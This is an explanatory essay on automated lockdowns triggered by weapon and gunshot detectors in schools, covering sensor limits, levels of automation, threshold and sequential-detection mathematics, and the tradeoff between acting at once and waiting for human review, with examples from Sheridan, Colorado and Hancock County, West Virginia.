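# Automated responses in networked security sensors: acting without human judgement, and the tradeoff between speed and error

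## How a detection becomes a locked door

A networked sensor system combines sensors, such as cameras and microphones, with software that interprets their signals and can send commands to locks, alarms or people. Buildings have had cameras and electric locks for decades, but usually a guard or a secretary watched the cameras and decided when to operate the locks. Software that recognises a gun in a video frame, or a gunshot in a second of sound, allows the system to act without that person. An automated response is an action the system takes on a detection without a person first approving it.

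Much of the public evidence comes from American schools. CoSN's *What Are Cyber-Physical Security Systems* (2025), a primer from an association of school technology staff, gives the typical example. Surveillance software detects a weapon, locks every entry point and notifies police and staff at the same time. Companies including Evolv, ZeroEyes and Omnilert sell weapons detection, which is common at concerts and professional sporting events, according to Education Week (2026). Schools have been slower to buy it. All 24 of Maryland's school systems answered a survey for the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). Four used camera software that detects weapons, and one used gunshot detectors. According to the same study, none of the devices it lists is fully accurate, so every alert needs a human check.

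Automated responses are attractive because they are fast, and a gunman can kill in the time a witness takes to find a phone. But the system can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, which is a detection when no threat is present, and a miss, which is a failure to detect a real threat. If a person checks each detection before the doors lock, a false alarm may take only a glance at a screen to dismiss. Without that check, it can lock doors, set off loudspeaker warnings and bring in the police.

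### One alarm, step by step

Suppose a pupil carries a folded black music stand down the north corridor of a school. A camera films the corridor, a small computer analyses the video, and the computer can send commands to the locks on nearby classroom doors. The school is invented, but the timings come from a prototype that engineers at Eastern Michigan University built and tested, described in *Audiovisual Gun Detection with Automated Lockdown and PA Announcing IoT System* (2026). ("PA" is the public address system and "IoT" the internet of things, meaning ordinary devices with a network connection.)

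The camera supplies a stream of still frames. With two cameras running, the prototype's computer shrinks and analyses about 19 frames a second from each. Errors can arise before analysis begins, because bad light, motion blur or someone passing in front of the camera may leave too little visible in a frame to tell a music stand from a rifle.

Next, a neural network, a program that has learned from labelled examples, turns each frame into a score between 0 and 1. The engineers trained theirs on pictures of volunteers holding replica guns or everyday objects such as brooms, books and water bottles. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the pupil is armed, because that chance also depends on the base rate, which is how often real threats occur in the place and period being watched. In a school corridor the base rate is extremely low. For the same reason, good results on test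 pictures are a poor guide to precision, the share of alarms that are true. The network missed 13 of 321 guns in its test set and flagged 19 of 351 harmless pictures, but nearly half the test pictures showed guns, a far higher proportion than among people in a school corridor.

The threshold is the strength of evidence at which the system raises an alarm or acts. The prototype uses 0.5. A higher threshold makes the system more likely to let the music stand pass without an alarm, but also more likely to miss a half-hidden pistol. For a given classifier, changing the threshold only trades false alarms for missed weapons, or the reverse.

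A detection must then pass two filters. First, at least two of the last three frames must score as a gun, which takes a fraction of a second. The computer then sends the current frame to GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check whether a real firearm is visible. This takes 0.93 seconds on average, and the alarm goes ahead only if both programs agree. The extra check can remove false alarms, but it can also make the system miss a real gun, although the computer may try again two seconds later. Volunteers who walked past carrying bags, chairs and black sticks set off no alarms, but it is uncertain how much the extra check helps. The engineers could not calculate the two programs' combined accuracy, and an object that misleads one image classifier may well mislead the other.

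Say the music stand passes both. About one second after it came into view, the detection is an alert.

In many commercial systems, a person must then approve the detection before the system acts, a step called human confirmation or a human in the loop. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) describes how a trained employee at the security firm VOLT AI watches a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment and decides whether to alert the school or the police. Omnilert offers a similar service but lets schools review the alerts themselves. ShotSpotter, a system for detecting gunfire across city districts, has also used human review. SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Deep Dive* describes an analyst who examines each suspected gunshot before the police hear of it. A reviewer can reject a true alarm or accept a false one. Accepting a false alarm sometimes results from automation bias,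 the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Review also takes time. The Eastern Michigan engineers, who were proposing a rival design, put the delay before a ZeroEyes notification at 25 to 30 seconds.

The engineers' own prototype has no such step. The computer directly contacts the access-control system, which controls which doors open and for whom, and sends a "close" message to each lock on the camera's list. An installer wrote that list in advance, and a mistake in it will lock the wrong doors. A forged message could close a door even when the camera has detected nothing, and the engineers leave this weakness to future work.

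The prototype's motor then needs about ten seconds to push the bolt 24 millimetres, so the software accounts for one of the eleven seconds between the first frame and the locked door. Adding a review of 25 to 30 seconds before the same lock would bring the total to 35 or 40 seconds. With a fast commercial lock, the review would account for nearly all of the delay. Sending a lock command also doesn't prove that the door is locked. The prototype reports "closed" once its motor has finished turning, which would happen even if the door were ajar. *Lockdown Procedures and AI* (2026), a guide from the security company Ambient.ai, advises operators to confirm the state of each door from monitored hardware and to time the whole path from detection to locked door under realistic load, because every extra platform in between adds delay.

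As the doors lock, the loudspeakers announce three times that a gun has been detected in the north corridor and that people should move to the south one. Security staff or police officers receive a phone alert with the picture, the location and directions. One of them opens the picture and sees that the detected object is a music stand.

The last step is cancellation, when that person can stop the announcement and reopen the doors from the phone. Anyone inside a classroom can also unlock its door with a push-button. Recalling people is harder, and the Ambient.ai guide warns that a response can continue after a reviewer has correctly dismissed the alert if not everyone responsible for escalating it is told.

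### What each sensor can and cannot detect

Cameras can detect a gun before anyone fires it, but they need a clear view. In January 2025 a pupil carried a handgun into a school in Nashville, Tennessee, and killed a 16-year-old girl. According to StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, investigators found that the school's Omnilert system missed the gun because of where the cameras were. Cameras cannot detect guns under clothing or in bags.

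Cameras also respond to shape, which is a poor guide to danger. The Robinson school district in Texas told Igbonoba about alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a dummy rifle of the kind marching bands spin. The same problem is less obvious in the Eastern Michigan tests. The engineers asked GPT-4.1 to tell real firearms from toys, but every gun in their corridor trials was a replica, and the system locked the door each time. They counted these as correct detections because the replicas were standing in for real guns. A pupil carrying a realistic replica would presumably trigger the lock too.

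Indoor gunshot detectors recognize a shot by its physical properties. Candy's *Shooter Alarm System in Enclosed Spaces*, a project summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, lists four: a sound level of 110 to 160 decibels, a duration of three to five milliseconds, a flash of light and a vibration. Indoors, echoes distort the sound, and speech, dropped books and fire alarms interfere with detection. Microphones need no line of sight, so they cover corners that cameras do not. But they detect nothing until someone has fired, and they miss knife attacks.

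Some detectors, such as the Eastern Michigan prototype, use sound alone. The prototype classifies one-second clips and locks the doors if a clip scores above 0.5. It has no second check because the engineers found cloud-based checking of sounds too unreliable to use. A scream about a foot from the microphone triggered it, but clapping, popping balloons and film gunfire did not.

Other detectors require an infrared flash as well as a bang, which rules out most loud noises. Security Sales & Integration's *Active Shooter Gunshot Detection Guide* explains that these detectors can miss a real shot, because a partition can hide the flash even though sound travels through walls and around corners. The guide, written by someone who managed life-safety products at the building-equipment company Johnson Controls, argues that some sound-only sensors do just as well. The manufacturer Shooter Detection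 Systems (2023) disputes part of this, specifying that its infrared sensor needs no direct line of sight to the weapon. Both accounts can be true if the sensor can detect a flash reflected within a room but not one behind a wall. Either way, the building's layout and the number of sensors matter. NPSA's *SDS Indoor Gunshot Detection System*, an entry in the British protective-security authority's catalogue, lists coverage of 233 square metres per sensor, a detection time under one second, and add-on modules that pass a detection to building alarms, access control and police dispatch.

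Detecting a concealed gun requires a signal that passes through cloth. Metal detectors do this at close range, but the simplest ones cannot distinguish keys from a pistol. A newer system from CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company, sends Wi-Fi signals across a school entrance and measures how they bounce off or pass through people and bags. Software trained on those patterns then estimates whether any of the objects is a gun. The limits of this method are still largely unknown. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reports that the company had trained the software on handguns and long guns but not on knives, and had not yet tested it on home-made "ghost" guns. No independent body had audited it when the first schools signed up.

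None of these sensors measures intent. The Ambient.ai guide notes that responding officers' weapons can set off a visual system. The system has correctly detected a gun, but the alert isn't useful.

### What the system can do with a detection

The mildest action is to notify someone. The next is to lock the outer doors to keep out a threat in the street while lessons go on inside, which security staff call "secure" or "lockout". A lockdown goes further, restricting movement inside the building by locking doors and having occupants hide from a threat there. Even then, people must be able to get out. Building codes protect this ability, known as egress, and a lock that bars entry from the corridor should still open from inside the room.

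A system can also unlock doors. Many electric locks open when the fire alarm sounds, so an alarm during a lockdown may undo part of it unless the designers planned for the conflict. The most serious step on the list is sending armed police.

These actions differ most in the effects that remain after a mistake. An action is reversible if someone can undo it before it does serious harm. The Eastern Michigan engineers describe their door-locking and announcements as reversible. A bolt can plainly be unlocked again, but it is less clear that someone could do so in time for a pupil who reaches a classroom door just after it has locked.

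Notification is often the safe end of the range, but that depends on who receives the message. In 2025 gun-detection software in a Maryland school system flagged a bag of crisps as a possible firearm. UNC Media Hub's *North Carolina public schools debate AI and technological approach to safety* recounts that officers with their guns out apprehended the pupil, searched him, found nothing and then showed him the picture. The software's part was an alert, but an alert that tells armed officers of a gun leaves them little room to wait, so it can work much like an automated action. CurvePoint stresses that its product alerts selected staff "quietly". In the Chartiers Valley district near Pittsburgh, StateScoop reports, those staff include school resource officers, who are police officers stationed in schools.

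### Where a person can stand in the chain

Engineers have a standard vocabulary for dividing work between people and machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The framework uses a ten-level scale, which Cummings (2014) sets out in full in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* The right-hand column of the table below applies the scale to a weapon alarm.

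| Level | Division of work | A weapon alarm at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help | A guard watches the video and locks the doors |
| 2 | It offers every possible option | A screen lists all available responses |
| 3 | It narrows the options to a few | The screen lists two or three |
| 4 | It suggests one | The screen proposes locking the north corridor, and the guard does it |
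| 5 | It carries out the suggestion if a person approves | The guard presses "approve" and the doors lock |
| 6 | It allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The doors lock in ten seconds unless the guard cancels |
| 7 | It acts, then always informs people | The doors lock and the guard's phone rings |
| 8 | It acts, and informs people only if they ask | The doors lock, and the guard learns why from the log |
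| 9 | It acts, and the computer determines whether to inform anyone | The doors lock, with or without a message |
| 10 | It acts on its own and ignores people | The doors lock and no one can override them |

At level 5, a person must confirm the action. Level 6 gives a person a veto, an arrangement also called "human on the loop", in which the system acts, or will act after a short delay, unless someone stops it. Level 7 also counts as human on the loop if a supervisor can halt or reverse the action in time. Otherwise, people can only review the action afterwards. The Eastern Michigan prototype locks doors at level 7.

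A system can have different levels of automation at different stages. Parasuraman and his co-authors applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. VOLT's service automates the first two almost entirely and leaves the decision to an employee. The level can also vary by action. In its guide, Ambient.ai recommends letting routine, reversible responses run under supervision but requiring a person to verify a weapon detection before any facility-wide locking. This advice carries some weight because the company sells AI security software and has an incentive to praise its speed.

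Cummings reports that critics mainly fault such scales for treating authority as something either the person or the machine holds, and for neglecting how the two might work together. She adds that the scales' makers never meant them as rigid design rules. For alarms, the scale also falls short because it records who may stop an action but not whether that person has the time or the evidence to do so. A guard who has ten seconds to veto an action and needs eight to open the video has only two seconds left to judge what it shows.

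People disagree about how much of this chain to automate. Some would let sensors act at once, because in a shooting the seconds lost to checking may do more harm than the false alarms. Others would require human confirmation before any consequential action, because detections are often wrong, and frightened or armed people act on them. A third group would cut the link between detection and response altogether, because they think the errors and the surveillance outweigh any time saved. A fourth would let the system act alone only within pre-authorised limits, meaning a set of actions that an accountable person has fixed in advance.

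## The mathematics of acting early or waiting

Anyone who connects a sensor to a lock must decide how much evidence to require before the door closes, and whether a person should check before or after it does. Two branches of mathematics can inform these decisions. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar in the Second World War, deals with a single judgement on uncertain evidence. Sequential detection, which grew out of industrial quality control, deals with evidence that keeps arriving, so it is always possible to wait for more. The worked examples show which quantities matter most. Their numbers are invented unless they come from a named source, and are not estimates of the danger in any real school.

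### How strong the evidence must be

Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000), use glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye, to illustrate the basic problem. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats everyone above 30 will treat some healthy people and send some sick ones home. In their breast cancer example, a doctor who lowers the threshold for acting from a 5 per cent chance of cancer to 2 per cent finds 15 more of every 100 cancers, but also alarms 30 more of every 100 women who have none.

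The scores from a gun detector overlap in the same way, and the best threshold follows from a comparison of two expected costs. Let q be the probability of a threat once the sensor's reading is in. Locking the doors does harm if there is no threat, so its expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. Leaving them open does harm if there is one, so its expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. Locking is the better choice when

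q ÷ (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss.

The left-hand side is the odds of a threat after the reading. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before the reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the reading is if there is a threat than if there is none. Substituting this gives the threshold rule. The system should act when

likelihood ratio > odds against a threat × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

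The cost of a false alarm here is how much worse the outcome is than if the system had correctly done nothing, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is than if the system had correctly responded. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, write the rule with costs defined this way for autonomous weapons, which have to separate targets from things that resemble them.

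Suppose that one in a million objects passing a camera is a gun, and that a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. To justify acting, the likelihood ratio must then exceed 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100. An object at this threshold has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a gun, so if misses are harmful enough, it can be right to act on alarms that are nearly always false. If a miss is only 100 times as harmful, the likelihood ratio must exceed 10,000, and the object must have about a 1 per cent chance of being a gun.

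In testing, the image network in the Eastern Michigan University prototype flagged guns at about 18 times the rate it flagged harmless pictures, so a flag on a single picture has a likelihood ratio of about 18. Such a flag would turn odds of one in a million into odds of 18 in a million. The prototype's later checks raise the ratio by an unknown amount.

People have to choose the cost ratio. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022), a report funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, calls the choice of an acceptable tradeoff an inherently subjective value judgement. It adds that aviation security officials already make this judgement implicitly, in ways that may neither optimise safety nor satisfy everyone affected. Any school that accepts a vendor's default threshold does the same. A school board could at least ask how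 many false alarms the setting treats as equal to one miss, which is the odds against a threat divided by the likelihood ratio at that threshold.

The average harm from an error can also differ a good deal from the typical harm. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) weight the value of each of the four outcomes (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections) by its probability, add the results, and choose the threshold with the highest total. In their example, a commuter looks at the sky each morning and either cycles or drives. A commuter who cycles loses 10 points in light rain and 90 in heavy rain, or 50 on average if the two are equally common. Most false lockdowns may likewise take up only a few minutes of lessons, but if one in a thousand ends in a serious injury, the average should include the harm from that injury.

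Even with the best threshold, a weak sensor makes many errors. The usual measure of a sensor's quality is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the centres of the two overlapping curves in standard deviations. Scurich and colleagues calculate that, when threats and non-threats are equally common and the two errors equally serious, a d′ of 1 gives an error rate of about 30 per cent and a d′ of 2 about 15 per cent. An error rate of 1 per cent requires a d′ above 4.5. Common diagnostic tests have values between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare.

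When threats are rare, a sensor must be much better at telling them from harmless objects. If both curves are bell-shaped, a sensor with a d′ of 3 that is set to flag only one harmless object in a million will detect about 4 per cent of guns. With a d′ of 6, it would detect 89 per cent. These figures depend on the far tails of the curves, which cannot be measured with a few hundred test pictures.

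### What share of alarms are true

Precision is easiest to calculate from yearly counts:

precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms).

Suppose a hypothetical school has 0.2 real attacks a year, or one every five years, and a system that detects 90 per cent of them. The system raises 0.18 true alarms a year on average. If it also raises two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, its precision is 0.18 ÷ 730.18, about 0.025 per cent, so roughly one alarm in 4,000 is true. If it raises one false alarm in ten years, or 0.1 a year, its precision is 0.18 ÷ 0.28, about 64 per cent. Douer and Meyer give the same calculation in probabilities, to describe how a rational operator should update on a machine's classification.

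Catching every attack would raise the first system's precision only from 0.025 to 0.027 per cent, whereas halving its false alarms would double it. The base rate matters just as much, and one attack every five years is far more than any ordinary school faces. At one attack in a thousand years, the system that raises one false alarm per decade would have a precision of about 0.9 per cent with the same equipment. Precision therefore depends on where a detector is used, so a vendor cannot give a single figure for every site. A later section covers the evidence on how often alarms turn out to be true in practice.

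One false alarm in ten years is a severe limit for a machine that makes many judgements a second. A camera that analyses 19 frames a second, for eight hours on each of 180 school days, examines nearly 100 million frames a year. It would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one frame in a billion. For a building with 100 such cameras to meet the same limit, each camera's false alarm rate would have to be a hundred times lower. No image classifier is close to this accurate on single frames, so designers combine many frames, which delays the alarm.

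### What a few more samples buy

In sequential detection, readings follow one pattern until some unknown moment and a different pattern afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising many before it. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page devised for the purpose. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the steps:

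1. For each new sample, take the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. The result is positive if the sample looks more like a threat and negative if it looks more like normal conditions.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero. Otherwise a quiet morning would build up a large negative total, and an attack would have to overcome it before the alarm could sound.
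4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

The total stays near zero until the change, then climbs. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with random readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading, a shift too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would make it react much faster, but would also have caused a false alarm at the 112th reading of the same data.

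When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly

mean delay ≈ ln(mean number of samples between false alarms) ÷ information per sample,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Information here means the average log-likelihood ratio of a sample taken during a threat. Its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds of a threat by about 2.7. The logarithm appears because evidence multiplies: each sample raises the odds by some factor, so a tenfold stricter standard takes a fixed number of extra samples instead of ten times as many. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes as close as any method can to the shortest possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rarer. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of Lorden's work, this was the first optimality result of its kind.

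If each frame supplies 0.5 nats, allowing one false alarm per million frames gives a delay of 13.8 ÷ 0.5, or about 27.6 frames. Allowing one per ten million gives about 32.2. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds 4.6 frames of delay, or about a quarter of a second at 19 frames a second. Even the standard of one false alarm per billion frames needs only about 41 frames, or a little over two seconds.

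The formula doesn't fit real cameras, mainly because it assumes that each sample brings fresh evidence. Successive frames of the same corridor are nearly identical, so the fortieth adds much less evidence than the first. A harmless object that looks like a gun is a worse problem, because it looks like one in every frame. The music stand from the earlier example would keep adding to the total, and waiting would only make the system more confident in its mistake. The formula is useful for false alarms caused by passing noise, such as blur or a flicker of light, but not for those caused by a misleading object that stays in view.

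The formula also assumes that the threat, once present, goes on producing evidence. A gunshot lasts a few milliseconds, so a microphone that waits for more evidence may get none until the next shot. It then makes sense to judge each sample alone, as the Eastern Michigan prototype does with its one-second sound clips. This is close to an older quality-control method called the Shewhart chart. The chart ignores earlier samples, but Xie and colleagues report that, for a given rate of false alarms, it maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment the change occurs.

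Even with a steady stream of evidence, real detectors can be much slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured the gap for software that monitors a language model's output to detect when the model starts making things up. Each sample was a token, which is a word or piece of a word. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the limit was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases they caught, but they caught fewer than a third. Including the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in its inputs, and recalibrating the score could not recover the rest. These figures don't carry over to video, but the same cause would delay a camera system, because the formula depends on the information that the software extracts.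 A camera system that extracted the same fraction of the available 0.5 nats would need about 124 samples instead of 27.6.

### Requiring two sensors to agree

Another way to cut false alarms is to act only when two sensors agree. Suppose a camera and a second sensor each raise a false alarm in one of every 1,000 harmless situations, and each detect 90 per cent of real threats. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in only one of every million harmless situations (0.001 × 0.001). But both will detect a real threat only 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the share of threats missed nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 per cent.

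If the sensors' errors are not independent, the chance that both are wrong is the first sensor's false alarm rate multiplied by the chance that the second is also wrong *when the first one is*. If a tenth of the harmless objects that set off the camera also set off the second sensor, both will be wrong in about one in 10,000 harmless situations, a hundred times as often as if the rate were 0.001 × 0.001. If every harmless object that sets off one also sets off the other, the second sensor removes no false alarms.

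Swets and colleagues make the general point that using the same information twice doubles its apparent weight and distorts the final probability. Combining the results of two image classifiers that examine the same frame carries this risk. A microphone and a camera share fewer causes of error, but if the doors wait for confirmation from the microphone, the benefit of the camera's early warning is lost.

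A rule that requires a yes from both sensors also discards information, because a confident reading from one cannot make up for a doubtful reading from the other. For a system that instead pools the full scores from two uncorrelated sensors, Douer and Meyer give the best possible combined sensitivity as the square root of d′₁² + d′₂². Two sensors that each have a d′ of 2 would together reach about 2.8, but usually less if one of them passed on only a yes or a no.

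A human reviewer is in effect a second detector, often looking at the same picture as the first. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled a machine and a person who watch partly correlated, noisy channels, with the person checking whatever the machine flags. They found that the best threshold for the pair differs from the best threshold for the machine alone, which is the one designers usually choose. The pair's performance depends heavily on how the person's way of monitoring interacts with the threshold. A vendor's accuracy figures for the software alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing a threshold when a guard will review the alerts.

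### Choosing between a person and a machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a test for whether a person or a machine should do a detection task. It applies the expected-cost reasoning of the threshold rule to both and assigns the task to whichever has the better expected value. The calculation uses each one's probability of a miss and of a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability of a failure.

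Suppose a million objects pass a checkpoint and one of them is a gun. A guard would miss the gun 40 per cent of the time and stop ten harmless objects. Software would miss it 10 per cent of the time and stop 1,000. Choosing the software would prevent an average of 0.3 misses per million objects but add 990 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than 3,300 false alarms (990 ÷ 0.3). Someone who considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm should choose the software, and someone who puts the ratio at 1,000 should choose the guard, even if they agree on how well each performs.

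The test is valuable because it makes people compare the machine with an actual guard, who also makes mistakes. But it treats a decision as right or wrong and ignores when it arrives. Two guards with identical error rates would score the same even if one answered in five seconds and the other in five minutes. A guard who has thirty seconds to study a picture will also probably make fewer errors than one who has three. Each detector's error rates therefore depend on the deadline, whereas the test requires fixed rates. Toshiyuki Inagaki's model of an engine failure during takeoff, described in a later section, includes such a deadline.

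Leaving out time also hides a difference between approval and veto. In Douer and Meyer's model, an operator who must authorise an action and one who may abort it face the same decision with the same information, and can have the same share of responsibility for the result. They differ only in whether they have to do something or can stay passive. But if the action is locking a corridor door, requiring approval leaves the door open while the operator decides, whereas a system with a veto locks it first.

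### Acting first or reviewing first

To bring time in, suppose that every alarm gets a human review and the only choice is whether the system acts before the review or after it. Five quantities matter:

- p is the precision.
- t is the time the review takes, in seconds.
- h is the harm that each second of delay allows during a real attack. It counts only harm that the action would have prevented.
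- f is the harm per second of a wrongful restriction, such as keeping people locked in a room.
- F0 is the harm done the moment a wrongful action starts, such as panic, a fall on the stairs or a pupil shut out of a classroom.

| | The threat is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Act first, review afterwards | no harm from delay | F0 + f × t |
| Review first, then act | h × t | no harm |

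Acting first has the lower expected harm when p × h × t is greater than (1 − p) × (F0 + f × t). Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × h × t gives

p ÷ (1 − p) > f ÷ h + F0 ÷ (h × t).

The left-hand side is the odds that the alarm is true. The condition assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to err under either arrangement, so the harm from the reviewer's mistakes roughly cancels out. But a false alarm that the reviewer wrongly approves causes the initial harm F0 either way, so F0 should strictly be multiplied by the share of false alarms that the reviewer would reject. If the reviewer rejects 90 per cent of them, the threshold falls by about a tenth.

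With h = 10, f = 0.01, F0 = 20 and t = 30, in arbitrary units of harm, the bar is 0.001 + 0.067, or about 0.068, which corresponds to a precision of only 6 per cent. The system with one false alarm in ten years has odds of 0.18 ÷ 0.1, or 1.8, well above the bar. The system with 730 false alarms a year has odds of 0.00025, far below it. Acting first prevents an average of 54 units of delay harm a year in each system, but wrongful lockdowns cause about 2 units of harm a year in the first and nearly 15,000 in the second.

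Most of the bar comes from F0, the harm done at the instant the bolt moves or the loudspeaker starts. Keeping people locked in for half a minute adds very little to it. The next table varies one assumption at a time, and its last column returns to the school where attacks come once in a thousand years.

| Assumption | Bar | 730 false alarms a year (odds 0.00025) | One false alarm in ten years (odds 1.8) | The same, with one attack in 1,000 years (odds 0.009) |
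|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.068 | review first | act first | review first |
| No immediate harm (F0 = 0) | 0.001 | review first | act first | act first |
| Review takes 5 seconds | 0.401 | review first | act first | review first |
| Review takes 5 minutes | 0.008 | review first | act first | act first |

The case for acting first is weaker when reviewers are quick, because acting first saves less time. A school whose alarms might wait five minutes for an answer has a much better reason to automate than one with a guard at the screen. The last column is the least favourable to automation. In the base case, even a detector with only one false alarm in a decade fails the test when attacks are as rare as they are in this more realistic school. It passes if the action does no immediate harm, which might be true of quietly locking an outer door that people can still open from inside.

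During a real attack, waiting for a person also allows far more harm than waiting for more sensor evidence. At ten units of harm a second, a thirty-second human review allows 300 units. The extra quarter-second that made false alarms ten times rarer in the CUSUM example allows about 2.4. As long as extra frames add new information, a designer should use them before considering anything slower. Human review is worth the thirty seconds for alarms that more frames cannot settle, such as the music stand.

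Treating h as constant is a simplification. In a real attack, most of the harm may occur in the first seconds, or none may occur until several minutes after a camera detects the gun, and locking the doors does not protect people in the same room as the gunman. Anyone applying the inequality in practice would have to replace h × t with an estimate of the harm the action would prevent during that interval.

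### When nobody can undo the action

The inequality gives acting first a large advantage, because the review ends a wrongful restriction after t seconds. If nobody can undo the action, a later review prevents nothing. The whole harm of the mistake, call it L, then takes the place of F0 + f × t, and the condition for acting first becomes

p ÷ (1 − p) > L ÷ (h × t).

Suppose the system sends armed officers into a building and a false alarm ends in a shooting, with L at 10,000 units. The bar is then 10,000 ÷ 300, or about 33 true alarms for every false one, which is a precision of 97 per cent. The system with one false alarm in ten years, which easily met the earlier bar, now fails. At 0.18 true alarms a year, it could have only one false alarm in about 185 years. Acting first still has one advantage, because a reviewer who comes afterwards cannot mistakenly call off a justified response, but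 this would rarely matter unless reviewers often rejected true alarms.

Few false alarms end so badly, and the harm from most actions falls between a lock that a guard can release and a death. The formula accounts for these cases by adding the probability of permanent harm, multiplied by its size, to F0. If 2 per cent of wrongful lockdowns caused permanent harm of 10,000 units, F0 would rise from 20 to 220 and the bar from 0.068 to about 0.73. The decision would then depend largely on a small, uncertain probability that a school with three past false lockdowns has almost no way to estimate.

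A single detection can therefore justify one action and not another. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision maker with several graded actions can set a separate threshold for each. On these invented numbers, the detector with one false alarm in ten years should lock the classroom doors at once, but it should hold the request for armed officers for thirty seconds so that someone can look at the picture.

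## The case for letting sensors act at once

People who want sensors to act at once believe that waiting for a person takes too long in a school shooting, where each second of delay does great harm. An attack lasts minutes at most, so a delay that would hardly matter in a burglary can take up much of it. Witnesses can mistake a shot down the corridor for a dropped table, and those who recognise it may be running or hiding instead of reporting it. Where only the front office can declare a lockdown, a teacher must first reach the office and be believed. Each further approval adds more delay. A sensor skips these steps and carries out a decision that administrators made in advance, without the pressure of an attack.

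Chris Dingman, whose company fitted gunshot detectors at an Indiana high school, says in Security Sales & Integration's *Indiana High School Deploys 3xLOGIC Gunshot-Detection Solution* (2022) that the earlier a response starts, the better. He has a commercial interest in detectors, but official records also show delays in calling for help. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examines 41 attacks by current or former pupils between 2008 and 2017. Someone notified outside police within a minute of the start in only 16 attacks, after one to five minutes in 12, and after more than five minutes in nine. These times cover only calls to police, and a school may lock its doors well before or after calling. Still, they give reason to doubt that a person will always raise the alarm promptly.

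### Sheridan School District

Sheridan School District, in the Denver suburb of Englewood, has automated every step from detecting a gunshot to locking down its schools. It has about 1,160 students and 250 staff, and its schools are less than eight miles from Columbine High School, the site of a 1999 massacre by two pupils. According to *A Colorado School District Listens for Lockdowns*, an article from the security professionals' association ASIS International, the district began to rethink its security after bank robbers hid from the police in its bus garage in 2014. A state grant paid for a combined video, audio and door-control system, and the district added gunshot sensors in 2020.

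When a sensor detects a shot, the access-control system starts a lockdown. Indoor loudspeakers repeat "Lockdown. Lights. Locks. Out of sight." in the recorded voice of that school's principal, while outdoor loudspeakers announce the emergency to anyone nearby. This takes about three seconds. The sensors also send the shot's location to the local police. No human approves any of these steps, though officers can override the locks with special key cards. The recorded order carries the principal's authority even if the principal is out of the building.

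The district tests the system in drills in which an officer fires blanks and runs through a school. It does not warn students beforehand. Stephen Garcia, the district's chief operations officer, told ASIS International that dispatchers can count the shots and that officers finish the drill faster than they would without the system. These results are good evidence that the links between sensor, lock and loudspeaker work, but Garcia's claim that the system "will definitely save lives" is a prediction.

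At the time of the article, the system could not tell the district's buildings apart, so a shot detected in one locked every site. Garcia called this the last glitch, but it is serious enough to change the calculation a good deal. If a gunman attacks one of five equally sized schools, locking the other four protects almost nobody, yet a false alarm affects five times as many people as it would if only one school locked. Students learn to open the door only to police, so people in every building would have to wait until an officer reached their door, which could take much longer than the half-minute review in the earlier example.

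### The West Virginia pilot

Hancock County, West Virginia, announced a gunshot detection system in October 2026 as a pilot for the rest of the state. A $600,000 state grant will pay for sensors in all eight of the district's school facilities. The Intelligencer's *Hancock County Schools to receive new active shooter alert system* (2026) describes a system that combines infrared sensors with microphones and is programmed with the sounds of 5,000 to 6,000 types of weapons fire. It should alert police and school officials within three seconds. Pat McGeehan, the state delegate who established the grant, argued that most casualties occur in the first few minutes and that the technology would "cut down that lead time".

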